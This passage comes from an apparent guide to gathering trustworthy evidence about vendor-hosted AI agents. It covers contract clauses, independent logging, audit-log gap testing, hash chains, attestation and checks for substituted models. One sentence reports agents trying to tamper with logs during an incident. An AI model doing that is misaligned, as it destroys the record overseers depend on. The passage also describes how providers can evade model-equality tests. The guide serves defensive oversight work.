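| Withheld material | An agreed examiner can read reasoning traces, system prompts and filter decisions, and answer the customer's questions | Written answers from the vendor, signed by a senior employee |
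| Use of the evidence | The customer may share records and findings with its insurer, regulators, lawyers and the courts | The same, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Export on termination | All logs about the customer's agents, including those the vendor's harness created, for at least 90 days after the contract ends | A full export before the customer closes its account |
| Failure to comply | If the vendor loses or refuses to supply a required record, the parties presume that it would have supported the customer's account | A reduction in fees and the right to leave without penalty |

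The definition of an incident comes first because many of the other duties depend on it. The presumption in the last row follows the approach of the Product Liability Directive, and vendors will probably resist it. They may accept it more readily if it covers only records in the schedule of named fields and excludes failures outside their control.

Preservation is the clause to insist on if the vendor will agree to only one. It costs the vendor little, it reveals no trade secrets, and it leaves time to argue about access later. It could read as follows:

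```
Within 24 hours of the customer's written request, the vendor will stop
the deletion of all records relating to the agents, users, sessions and
dates named in the request. This includes records that the vendor does
not normally show to customers. The vendor will require its suppliers to
do the same and will tell the customer within three working days which
records exist, who holds them and which have already expired. The vendor
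will keep the records until the customer releases them, or for 12 months
if the customer does not renew the request.
```

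## Keeping a record outside the vendor's systems

A contract can require a vendor to preserve its logs, but the vendor still writes them and may hold the only copy. Customers can depend less on the vendor by collecting their own evidence. The five methods below are listed roughly from least to most effort.

The methods differ mainly in who writes the record. Suppose the accounts assistant's harness logs the wrong recipient for an email. An export made a minute later will contain the same error, because exporting protects an entry only from later loss, deletion or editing. A mail server that the customer runs writes its own entry as the message leaves, so the harness's mistake does not affect that entry.

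| Method | What it captures | What it misses | Main cost | Independent of the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled export | Whatever the vendor's log contains | Whatever the vendor did not record or release | A script and storage | No; it is a copy |
| Separate accounts for the agent | Its actions in each connected system | Prompts, reasoning and usually who asked | Setting up accounts and permissions | Yes, if the vendor does not run the connected system |
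| Telemetry | Tool calls, approvals and sometimes text | Reasoning; often the text of hosted sessions | A collector and someone to maintain it | Partly; the vendor's software writes the events |
| Gateway | Requests and responses that pass through it | Traffic that takes another route | Delay, and one more system that can fail | Yes, if the customer runs it |
| Customer-hosted sandbox or tools | Commands, file changes and connections | The model's full input and any tools that run elsewhere | Engineering staff | Yes, for whatever runs there |

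### Exporting the vendor's logs on a schedule

An export job is a script that downloads new log entries every hour or every day. Some vendors effectively require customers to run one. OpenAI, for example, keeps compliance logs for only 30 days and tells customers who need them for longer to download them continuously. It provides sample scripts for this (OpenAI, 2025).

A badly timed job can miss sessions without producing an error message. Anthropic says that new activity in local sessions usually takes a few minutes to appear in search results. A job that runs at 11:00 and searches for sessions active since 10:00 may therefore miss one that ended at 10:59. The 12:00 run will miss it too, because it covers only sessions active since 11:00. Anthropic advises starting each search a few minutes before the previous run began and then removing the duplicates. Periodically repeating the search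 over an older period is more thorough.

Remote sessions need a different approach because customers can filter them by start time but not by last activity. If a session lasted all day, a job that collects each hour's new sessions would miss everything after the first download. The job should keep listing older sessions and download again any whose last-update time has changed.

The job should also request tool inputs and results at the maximum length available. At Anthropic's default limit of 10,000 bytes, the customer would archive truncated text and might not notice until the vendor's fuller copy was gone.

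### Giving the agent its own accounts

If an agent has a separate account in every system it uses, its actions will appear under its own name in those systems' logs. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, works this way in shared channels. According to Anthropic, it posts in Slack as the Claude app and writes code on GitHub as the Claude GitHub App. In every other connected tool, it uses a service account (an account for software instead of a person) that the customer creates.

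In the invoice example, the mail server's entry would then name the accounts assistant instead of m.okafor.

The entry still would not show who had asked for the email. Anthropic states that Claude Tag has no log of every task and who requested it. Pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub link back to the Slack thread where the work began, which usually shows who made the request. For other tools, an investigator has to match the time of the action with a thread or a transcript.

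This method also depends on what the connected system logs. If a mail server records sent messages but not searches, its log would show the email to the fraudster but not the search that found the false address.

A log on a system the vendor does not run is strong evidence that an action took place, because the vendor cannot rewrite it. The log is weaker evidence of who took the action. Anthropic stores the agent's credentials and attaches them to requests as they leave the sandbox, so the log shows only that someone or something used the agent's account. Customers should create one account per agent and never let staff or other software use it.

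Separate accounts can also widen access to data. Everyone in a Slack channel can use whatever Claude can reach from that channel, regardless of their own permissions. An employee who cannot open the payroll database could request payroll data from an agent that has access. The customer therefore has to limit both the account's permissions and the channel's membership.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, a workspace agent can similarly use either the account of the person running it or a shared "agent-owned" account. OpenAI recommends a service account for the shared option, but the employee who builds the agent can connect a personal account instead. The connected system's log would then show the builder's name for actions that colleagues requested. Agents in Slack must use shared connections, so customers should check those agents first.

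### When the agent acts under a person's login

In a private conversation, Claude Tag uses the employee's own connections and credentials, so the connected tools record most of its work under the employee's name. In a channel, it can also use an employee's personal connection for part of a task if the employee allows it. The work from one Slack thread may therefore be split between the service account and the employee's name, and an investigator who searched only for the service account would miss some of it.

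AWS has a partial solution for agents that reach its services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. AWS lets these agents use a person's credentials, but its own MCP server adds a marker to each request before passing it on. AWS's *CloudTrail*, a training exercise, shows customers how to find the marker in their logs and separate agents' actions from people's. AWS says customers can also write access rules that depend on the marker, for example to let an agent read files but not delete them, even when that person may do both.

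The MCP server adds the marker only to requests that go through it. If the agent ran a command that contacted AWS directly with the same credentials, the log entry would probably look like the employee's own work.

Most systems have no marker that distinguishes an agent's actions from those of the employee whose account it uses. The network address may help, since a hosted agent's requests usually come from the vendor's servers rather than the employee's laptop. A safer policy is to require separate accounts for any agent that can move money or delete data. With Claude Tag, the customer can also turn off private conversations for the whole organisation.

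### Streaming telemetry to the customer's collector

Telemetry is data that software sends out automatically as it runs. The customer sets up a server, called a collector, to receive this data, and the agent's software sends it there within moments. Nobody at the vendor can then edit or delete the customer's copy.

Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* lists the events that Cowork can send. They cover prompts, tool calls, the folders employees connect, and whether a person approved each action or the software allowed it automatically. Most events also include the employee's email address, so the customer can usually tell whose session an approval came from.

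By default, current versions send only metadata. The customer can add the text of prompts, responses and tool inputs through a setting on each employee's computer. Sessions started from the web or a phone, and scheduled tasks in the cloud, always send only metadata regardless of this setting. If the accounts assistant ran as a scheduled Cowork task every Monday, the customer would learn that it had called an email tool and whether the call had succeeded, but not who received the message.

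The record's independence from the vendor also depends on where the session runs. Anthropic says that when a Cowork session runs on an employee's computer, Cowork sends events over the computer's own network connection, so they never depend on Anthropic's log storage. Anthropic's software still writes the events, so a fault in it could affect both the telemetry and the transcript. When the session runs in Anthropic's cloud, telemetry is closer to a fast export of Anthropic's own records.

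Anthropic documents a Claude Code setting that saves the body of each request to the model, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and the tool definitions. Investigators need the complete model input, which none of the compliance exports guarantees. The request body contains that input, except for the model's earlier reasoning. One version of the setting truncates each saved request at about 60 kilobytes. Another saves the full text to files, which the customer then has to collect from the machine.

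Customers can also configure Claude Code's cloud sessions, which the Compliance API leaves out, to send events to a collector.

Claude Tag is harder to set up. Everyone who uses the environment can read its telemetry settings, and Anthropic warns customers not to put a collector's password there. A collector without a password might accept false entries from anyone who can reach it, so the customer would have to restrict access another way, such as by network address. The events also do not reliably identify who called the agent.

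OpenAI's Codex has an equivalent export. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes an export that is off by default and covers prompts, approvals and tool results. It omits the text of prompts unless the customer asks for it, and it includes only a snippet of each tool's output.

An agent may be active even when the collector receives no telemetry. Developers using Claude Code can turn off some signals unless an administrator locks the settings. If the script that supplies the collector's login details fails, the collector receives nothing from that session. The customer should set an alert for when an agent that normally sends events stops sending them.

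Niemi describes how Elastic collects this telemetry from its own engineers' use of Claude Code and Cowork. Elastic sells the software that stores the events, so its example is better evidence that the method is practical than that it is worth the price.

### Passing traffic through a gateway

A gateway is a server that receives each request, records it and passes it on. A model gateway sits between the harness and the model, and a tool gateway sits between the agent and the systems it acts on.

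A model gateway suits agents whose harness runs on the customer's side. Claude Code and Codex have a setting that sends model traffic to an address the customer chooses. The gateway can then record every prompt and response in full, although any reasoning arrives summarized or encrypted. In a fully hosted agent, the harness and the model exchange messages inside the vendor's infrastructure, so the customer has nowhere to put a gateway.

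A tool gateway can work with a hosted agent as long as the agent can reach the customer's systems only through it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced MCP tunnels, which connect a hosted agent to tools inside a customer's private network. The customer runs the software that receives each tool call, so the customer can record the inputs and the result. That software is a better place for the log than the tunnel, because Anthropic encrypts the tunnel's traffic end to end.

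A customer's gateway cannot record tool calls that stay inside the vendor's environment, such as Claude Tag's web searches, which run on Anthropic's servers. If the false address for invoice 4471 came from a web search, the gateway would have a record of the email but not of the search.

A vendor-run gateway does not fill this gap. Claude Tag's other outbound requests pass through an Anthropic gateway called Agent Proxy, except for GitHub traffic, which uses a separate one. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, the company records every network call made with the agent's credentials. But customers can download only a "best effort" export of network events, which Anthropic warns may omit requests that went through. Anthropic may hold a fuller record than it exports, but a missing entry in the export does not prove that no request was made. Anthropic tells customers to check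 the connected service's log as well.

Companies that sell gateways tend to overstate how much the gateways record. hoop.dev says that its gateway and CloudTrail together give "a full picture" of infrastructure and business actions, but by its own description the gateway records only the requests that pass through it. The gateway also stores the credentials for the systems behind it, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. Before buying a gateway, a customer should ask the supplier which routes bypass it, then block those routes on the network.

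Gateways also slow the agent down. If a gateway adds 50 milliseconds to each request, a session with 20 model calls and 20 tool calls takes two seconds longer. That hardly matters when the agent is processing an invoice, but it may annoy someone waiting for a chat reply. Failures matter more, because the customer has to decide in advance whether the agent should stop when the gateway fails or carry on without a record. For an agent that makes payments, stopping is usually better.

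### Running the sandbox or the tools

The customer can also run the environment where the agent does its work. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes this setup for Managed Agents. Anthropic places each session in a queue, and a worker program on the customer's machine collects it. The model runs on Anthropic's side and requests tool calls. The worker carries out each call and sends back the result.

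The worker therefore has each command before the command runs, and each result before Anthropic receives it. A customer that logs both has a first-hand record of what the agent did on that machine, and can add the operating system's logs of file changes and network connections. If the tool that sends email also runs there, the customer can log the recipient's address before the message leaves.

Hosting the sandbox does not let customers record every tool call. Anthropic's servers contact MCP tools separately, so a call to an outside MCP service may never pass through the customer's machine. Customers who run a tool themselves can avoid this by having the worker provide it directly. Anthropic also runs the harness and controls what is trimmed or summarised before the model's next step.

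The agent may be able to change logs stored on the machine where it works. Anthropic's *Security model* notes that tools run with the worker's permissions. During the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to tamper with logs. The worker should send each log entry to another machine immediately, using an account that can add entries there but not change or delete them.

Hosting the sandbox is the most expensive method. The customer becomes responsible for securing it, controlling its network access, protecting its keys and deleting session data on time. For a related product that runs Claude Code sessions on customers' machines, Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* strongly recommends the hosted version to most companies and tells the rest to plan for engineering staff. That product also carries a security risk, because the customer's machine runs code chosen by the model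 for anyone allowed to start a session. According to Anthropic, this includes every member of the customer's Anthropic organisation. For a customer that only wants better logs, the added work and risk may outweigh the benefit.

Some customers could also run the harness themselves. Anthropic offers a version of the whole Managed Agents service that runs on customers' own infrastructure, and VentureBeat reports that OpenAI added local execution to its software kit for agents in April 2026.

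### Joining the records

Separate records are much more useful if they share identifiers. In this invented example, the email tool runs on the customer's server, and the harness passes it the identifier of each tool call:

| Record | Identifiers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exported transcript | Session ses-7f21, tool call call-5c08 | m.okafor's request and the forged email |
| Customer's email tool | Tool call call-5c08, message a81f | The recipient and text that the agent supplied |
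| Mail server | Message a81f, account accounts-assistant | Confirmation that the message left |

The email tool's record connects the transcript to the mail server's record because it shares an identifier with each. Without it, an investigator would have to match the two by time, account and recipient, which works for an isolated email but not when an agent sends several a second.

Anthropic's telemetry uses a prompt identifier to link everything that followed from one request, and Claude Code also gives each tool call its own identifier. With tracing turned on, Claude Code can send a trace identifier to MCP tools that it contacts over the web. If a tool logs that identifier, the customer can match the tool's record to Claude Code's exactly.

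Customers should test the links between their sources of evidence before relying on them. By default, Claude Code stops sending the trace identifier when a customer routes model traffic through a gateway, so adding a gateway as a source of evidence can break the link between two others. A separate setting restores the identifier. Anthropic also warns that the fields linking telemetry to Claude Code's transcript files may change with any release.

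AWS says customers can choose the session and trace identifiers when they call an agent on its AgentCore platform. The customer's application can store those identifiers with the name of the employee who made the request before the agent starts work, so the customer does not depend on the platform for that record.

Once the records are joined, the customer can compare them for gaps, which the next section explains.

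### Protecting the second archive

Every method here creates another store of sensitive data. Even with all text turned off, Cowork's telemetry includes the names of connected folders, and a name like "Redundancies 2027" can reveal sensitive information. Error messages can repeat parts of a request. Some older versions of the desktop app also send prompts and responses unless the customer explicitly turns this off, so a company that believes it collects only metadata should check what its collector has received.

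The collector can remove or mask details before storing an event. The retention periods and legal holds discussed earlier should cover these copies too, or a prompt that the vendor deletes after 30 days could remain in the customer's monitoring system for years.

The agent's account should have no access to the archive. If the accounts assistant could search it, one forged email might make the assistant reveal months of other people's prompts.

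## Testing whether the vendor's record is complete and unaltered

In September 2024, Microsoft lost part of its customers' security logs. In 2025, its audit log sometimes omitted files that Copilot had opened. Customers could not have discovered either problem by reading the log, because a missing entry looks the same as an action that never happened. To find a gap, a customer needs another source that shows what the log should contain.

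### Two gaps in Microsoft's logs

The 2024 loss began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September. Microsoft uses programs called monitoring agents (unrelated to AI agents) to upload log entries to its internal logging platform. While fixing a bug in the log collection service, its engineers exposed another that stopped some of these programs from uploading, according to the company's review, quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft fails to collect critical security logs, exposing customers to risks*. The programs kept saving entries locally, but once that storage filled up, new entries overwrote older ones.

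Mitiga, a cloud-security company, lists the dates for each service. Microsoft detected the fault on 5 September and introduced a workaround on 19 September, but some logs had gaps until 3 October. Those logs included sign-in records from Entra, Microsoft's identity service.

Microsoft said it had contacted every affected customer, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers that had lost data and received no notice. Some notices may have gone to the wrong people. Microsoft posted them in its administration portal, and cloudscout.one's *MC903318* (2024), an archived entry for one notice, states that only a global administrator or a designated "privacy reader" could open the notice. A customer should give the privacy reader role to someone on its security team.

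The Copilot gap was smaller but harder to notice. In July 2025, an employee of Pistachio, a security-training company, found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording that it had opened it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that the company found the problem while testing its own software, so it could also have happened to customers by chance. By design, Microsoft records this kind of access as a Copilot interaction instead of an ordinary file access, so when the Copilot record omitted the file, customers had no file-access entry to compare it with.

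Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it on its own servers by mid-August. It told Pistachio that it did not plan to inform customers. Another researcher had reported the same fault a year earlier. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* tested Copilot and found that the audit records named the files again. Neither account mentions Microsoft restoring the missing entries. Investigators should not rely on the log to rule out Copilot having accessed a file before 18 August 2025.

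### Performing known actions

A customer can test a log by having the agent do something and checking whether the log contains it. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test from August 2025. The researchers created an agent in Copilot Studio, changed its settings, published it and shared it. They waited 24 hours to allow for delays in logging, then searched the log.

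The audit log was missing four kinds of event that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged by default: sharing an agent, publishing it, changing how users sign in to it, and changing its conversation logging. Someone could have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change.

Microsoft fixed all four by October. When Datadog repeated the test in November, two were missing again, and in March 2026 it still could not produce them consistently. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. For a fifth kind of event, Microsoft decided that the log was working as intended and changed the documentation. Customers should therefore repeat their tests regularly and compare the results with both the current documentation and the version they relied on when they bought the product.

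Before a test, the customer should write down each action, the account that will perform it and the planned time. A distinctive invoice number in each request makes the entries easier to find. After the test, the customer waits longer than the vendor's usual logging delay, exports the log and compares it with the written list. The customer should check every field it needs, since an entry may be present but lack the file name.

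The number of actions needed depends on how small a gap the customer wants to find. Suppose the log loses a share *p* of events at random. Each action then has a 1 − *p* chance of appearing, and all *n* actions appear with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one gap is:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing event, a customer must check enough actions, *n*, that (1 − *p*)^*n* is no more than 0.05, where *p* is the share of events missing. So *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). If 1% of events are missing, that gives 298.1, so the customer must check 299 actions.

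| Share of events missing | Actions for a 95% chance | Actions for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |

For small gaps, dividing three by the share of events missing gives a good estimate of how many test actions a customer needs for a 95% chance of detecting the gap. A customer that performs 299 actions and finds all of them in the log can be fairly confident that it is losing less than 1% of events. A loss rate just under 1% could still be serious, since at 5,000 sessions a day it would leave almost 50 unrecorded.

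The formula also requires every event to have the same chance of going missing, which is rarely true of real faults. Suppose a log omits everything the agent does in Slack, and Slack accounts for 1% of the customer's use. According to the formula, 299 actions have a 95% chance of revealing the gap, but if the tester performs all of them in the web application, the chance is zero. Datadog found gaps of this kind. The log recorded the creation of an agent but not its publication, so a tester who created 1,000 agents without publishing any would have missed the fault.

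A better test covers each kind of request separately. The customer can list the tools the agent uses, the ways employees reach it and the possible outcomes, such as success, failure and refusal, along with scheduled runs and unusually long inputs. If the log loses every event of one kind, a single action of that kind will reveal the loss. If it loses half of them, five actions have a 97% chance of revealing it. Five tests for each of 40 kinds comes to 200 actions, which a script can easily perform. Finding a 5% loss within every kind would take 59 tests of each, or 2,360 in all.

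Even this list will miss a fault that depends on something nobody thought to vary. Adding a random sample of real requests, along with the customer's own record of what happened, helps cover combinations the testers did not expect.

A single batch of test actions can miss a fault. The 2024 fault affected only some of Microsoft's monitoring programs, so 299 actions sent through one server in an hour might all have been logged while other servers were losing entries. A test in August would also have found nothing. A customer can instead schedule one harmless action on a dummy file every hour and vary the route. If a new fault removed 20% of entries at random, 14 hourly actions would have about a 96% chance of revealing it.

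### Matching the vendor's log to other records

Testing with known actions covers only a sample of what an agent does, while reconciliation compares every real action in the vendor's log with the customer's other records. As the previous section explained, shared identifiers make this matching much more reliable.

Suppose the mail server recorded 400 messages from the accounts assistant's account yesterday, and the vendor's log contains 396 of them. The other four need an explanation. The customer should also look for messages in the vendor's log that the mail server did not record.

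| Difference | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| On the mail server but not in the vendor's log | The vendor's entry is late or missing; the export skipped it; someone else used the agent's account | The vendor's interface, then the account's sign-in records |
| In the vendor's log but not on the mail server | The call failed; the mail server's log has a gap | The tool result and the mailbox |
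| In the vendor's log twice | The agent sent two messages; the vendor delivered one event twice | The event identifiers |
| In both, with different recipients | One system recorded the address incorrectly | The message itself |

Microsoft's activity feed can contain duplicates, as OpenAI's log files can. The feed delivers data "at least once", according to Splunk, whose software collects logs. If a customer compares only the totals, four duplicates could hide four missing events.

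The fault may also be in how records are delivered. The security company WatchGuard reports in *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) that a task delivering Microsoft 365 data to its monitoring service stopped working properly on 24 January, and that normal service returned two and a half days later. Microsoft's built-in alerts continued to work. Customers should therefore search at the source before concluding that a vendor failed to record something.

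Reconciliation works only for actions that leave a second record, so it cannot check mailbox searches if the mail server does not log them. The method is also weaker when the same company runs both systems, because one fault may remove an entry from both logs.

A vendor may calculate a customer's bill from the same log the customer wants to check. According to Mitiga, missing records from Microsoft's Trusted Signing service led Microsoft to undercharge customers during the 2024 log loss, so those bills were not an independent check. Before using token charges to check an agent's log, a customer should ask how the vendor counts tokens.

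### Detecting later changes

Someone could edit or delete entries in a log that was once complete. A hash, the short code introduced earlier for checking retrieved documents, can reveal such changes. With SHA-256, a widely used method that produces a 256-bit hash, nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash.

The customer must keep the hash somewhere the person editing the file cannot reach. Otherwise, that person can change the file, calculate a new hash and replace the old one.

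A hash chain extends this protection to a growing log. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it. In this example, H stands for the hash calculation, and the codes are invented and shortened:

```
entry 1:  10:14:21  agent reads email msg-20881
hash 1  = H(entry 1)            = 4be1...

entry 2:  10:14:29  m.okafor approves an email
hash 2  = H(entry 2 + hash 1)   = 90c7...

entry 3:  10:14:32  agent sends message a81f
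hash 3  = H(entry 3 + hash 2)   = d25a...
```

If someone changes the email in entry 1 to msg-20882, hash 1 changes, which changes hashes 2 and 3. If someone deletes entry 2, hash 3 no longer matches, because it was computed partly from hash 2. Anyone with the original hash 3 can detect either change.

Without that saved hash, the chain offers little protection against whoever runs the log. The vendor could edit entry 1, recalculate all three hashes and present a chain that looks consistent. It could also delete entry 3 and present the first two as the whole log. Sending each customer the latest hash every hour would take only 768 bytes a day, and the customer could use any saved hash to check everything before it.

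Customers can use hashes and digital signatures to check the logs from AWS CloudTrail, which records requests to AWS services. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail calculates a hash for every log file it delivers. Each hour it also delivers a digest file that lists the past hour's log files and their hashes and includes the previous digest's signature. AWS signs each digest with a private key, and the customer checks the signature with the matching public key.

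The checking software starts with a recent digest and works backward. If a digest is missing or invalid, AWS reports the period that the software could not validate. A customer can also confirm that AWS delivered no log files during a particular period. An intruder who deletes an hour of logs therefore cannot make that hour look inactive.

According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, the feature is on by default for trails that customers create in the web console, but those who use the command line must request it. Turning it on only produces the digests, so someone still has to run the check. A customer that has moved its logs may need its own checking tool, which it can build using the method in AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*.

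CloudTrail's signatures are most useful against an intruder or a dishonest employee in the customer's own account. They do not protect against a false entry that AWS writes before signing. They also cover only CloudTrail's files, so the customer must separately protect prompts and agent traces stored elsewhere.

A Merkle tree makes it practical to check one entry in a very large log. The software hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and repeats the process until one hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes *h1* to *h4*, the calculation is:

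root = H( H(*h1* + *h2*) + H(*h3* + *h4*) )

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the vendor supplies *h4* and the combined hash of the first two entries. The customer uses them to recalculate the root. In a log of a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A vendor could therefore prove that one customer's entry was in a shared log without revealing other customers' prompts.

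The vendor could still show different roots to different customers. Outside witnesses can prevent this by collecting each root, checking that the new log extends the old one and publishing the result. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' audit trails on a blockchain, where many computers hold copies. Another research proposal, *NovaFabric* (2026), combines tamper-evident records with the ability to replay an agent's run. Vendors could build on Google's Trillian, which is open-source software for logs of this kind.

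| Method | What a successful check proves | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Hash that the customer saved | The file is the same as when the customer saved the hash | Whether anyone changed it earlier |
| Hash chain, with a recent hash saved elsewhere | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered earlier entries since then | Anything after the saved hash |
| CloudTrail's signed digests | The log files match those AWS delivered | Whether CloudTrail recorded every event |
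| Merkle tree with outside witnesses | The entry is in the log, and the witnesses saw the same log | Whether the vendor left events out |

None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the vendor wrote it. If the harness logged the wrong recipient, every hash and signature would still match.

### Proving which software ran

*A Case for the Accountable Cloud* (Haeberlen, 2009) proposes that customers and cloud providers should both be able to check whether a service is running as agreed and, if it isn't, establish who is responsible. This would also protect honest providers, because a customer's own error can look like a fault in the cloud.

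*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to test whether an operator's record is complete and unaltered. The system runs ordinary software inside a simulated computer and records evidence that the operator cannot later disown. An auditor can then replay the recorded inputs on a correct copy of the software and look for differences. The paper's example is the online game Counter-Strike, in which each player's computer keeps track of that player's ammunition, so the other players normally have to trust it.

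Replay is harder with a language model because small differences in how computers round numbers can change the output, even when the model always picks its most likely next token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different outputs. An auditor who expected an exact match would accuse many honest vendors.

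With attestation, the hardware reports which software it has loaded, so the customer does not need to replay the agent's run. The customer sends the machine a random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing that number and a hash of the software. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the expected one. Because the number is new each time, the vendor cannot reuse an old report.

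*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs AI agents and their model in protected memory that the cloud company cannot read. Separate software, which the agents cannot change, checks each tool call against the customer's rules and writes a tamper-evident log. When the agent finishes, the customer receives the result with the relevant part of the log and can verify that a genuine copy of Omega produced both.

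For the invoice request, the log could show which model and agent ran and which tool call the agent made. The customer could also have blocked the message by setting a rule that limited emails to approved addresses.

On average, each step took 7% longer with Omega than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way of separating programs. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, though Omega can reuse most of these results. Attesting each input and output added about 0.2 seconds.

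Omega is still a prototype. Bodea and colleagues tested it with a small model, and without the trusted start-up process and one of the hardware protections in their design. They estimated that the missing hardware protection would add very little delay. The design does not defend against physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting this hardware to agents a significant engineering challenge.

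If the vendor keeps its harness secret, attestation only lets the customer verify the hash of a program it has never seen. An independent reviewer would have to inspect the program, publish its hash and repeat the process after every update. Even then, attestation would not show that the agent acted sensibly, because an agent running the approved software may still trust a forged email.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) covers a different arrangement, in which one company runs the harness and another supplies the model. An outside notary certifies the encrypted exchange between them, so the company running the harness can prove, without revealing passwords, what the model company returned. In most of the researchers' tests, certified requests took less than three times as long as ordinary ones.

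If a software company used this method for the accounts assistant, it could prove that the model had chosen the fraudster's address and that the company's own harness had not inserted it. Grigor and colleagues assume that the model company is honest. They also acknowledge that whoever runs the agent can withhold results, so a customer can authenticate the records it receives but cannot tell whether any are missing.

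### Checking which model answered

An investigator may also need to know whether the model named in the log produced the response. A vendor might run a cheaper model instead, or a compressed ("quantized") version of the named model that stores its numbers less precisely.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for models whose weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, are public. The tester sends the same prompts to the vendor's service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are:

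distance = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the vendor's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

Similarity here is the average number of positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If one model produced both groups, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. The tester then shuffles the answers between the groups many times to see how large a distance chance alone would produce.

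The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression when it used about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per test. Eleven of the services gave answers significantly different from those of Meta's published weights. The cause could be compression, a software error or a different model, so a failed test does not prove the provider was dishonest.

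A dishonest provider could defeat this test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a full model with answers from a compressed version. When the compressed version supplied only 20% of the answers, the test detected the substitution about as often as it would raise a false alarm. Asking the model its name is even less reliable, because an instruction in the system prompt can change the answer. Providers can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

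Later tests are harder for the vendor to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids unusual patterns of requests, but the tester still needs a genuine copy of the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses an everyday question and compares how often the model gives each one-token answer.

Customers cannot obtain the weights of models such as Claude and GPT, but they can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds reference fingerprints for 16 models, including some from the Claude and GPT families, to test services that pass requests on to another company's model. The method could help a customer whose agent vendor buys its model from another company, if the customer can send prompts to the model directly.

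Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 model endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on a medical test through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. Most sellers in the wider group the researchers identified were anonymous individuals, so these figures are weak evidence about established agent vendors. The researchers also caution that a fingerprint check supports a conclusion about the model but does not prove it, and that a service may change after passing.

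Karvonen and colleagues offer a more precise method. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random choices. If the vendor and the checker use the same seed, the checker can feed the recorded input and response into a trusted copy of the model and see whether it would have chosen the same tokens. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched despite the rounding differences. The method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

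It requires no extra computing by the vendor and works on existing responses, so it is promising for investigations. An independent examiner with access to the vendor's model could test the response that contained the invoice email. The vendor would need to have kept the complete model input, the seed and the other run settings. A response that someone had substantially rewritten would probably also fail the test.

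Mathematical proofs could remove the need for a trusted copy, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a medium-sized model. Proving a 2,000-token response would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes a lighter method, in which the vendor commits to a record of the model's internal activity for each response. This matters because a vendor that supplies evidence only on request could use a cheap model for customers and run the advertised one when someone checks. The reported tests used small models.

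The service around a model can also change while the model name stays correct. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that ordinary maintenance can alter what a service delivers even when the provider considers the model unchanged. A bug once stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens, and nobody detected it for weeks. A customer can watch for such changes by running the same prompts every week and comparing the answers with earlier ones.

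These tests are harder to run on a hosted agent. The harness adds its own instructions, may call tools and may use several models for one task, so the customer often has no plain answer to compare. Repeating a test can show that the agent's behaviour has changed, but the cause could be the model, the harness or a tool.

### What agent vendors offer

The documentation for the agent products covered earlier does not describe any attestation or signed transcript that customers can check themselves. Customers still have to trust OpenAI that its compliance files are "immutable" and Anthropic that its session log is "append-only".

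Some smaller projects have gone further. According to Grigor and colleagues, ElizaOS, an agent-building toolkit popular in the cryptocurrency industry, has experimental support for attested hardware. But they found no platform that fully removed the need to trust whoever runs the agent.

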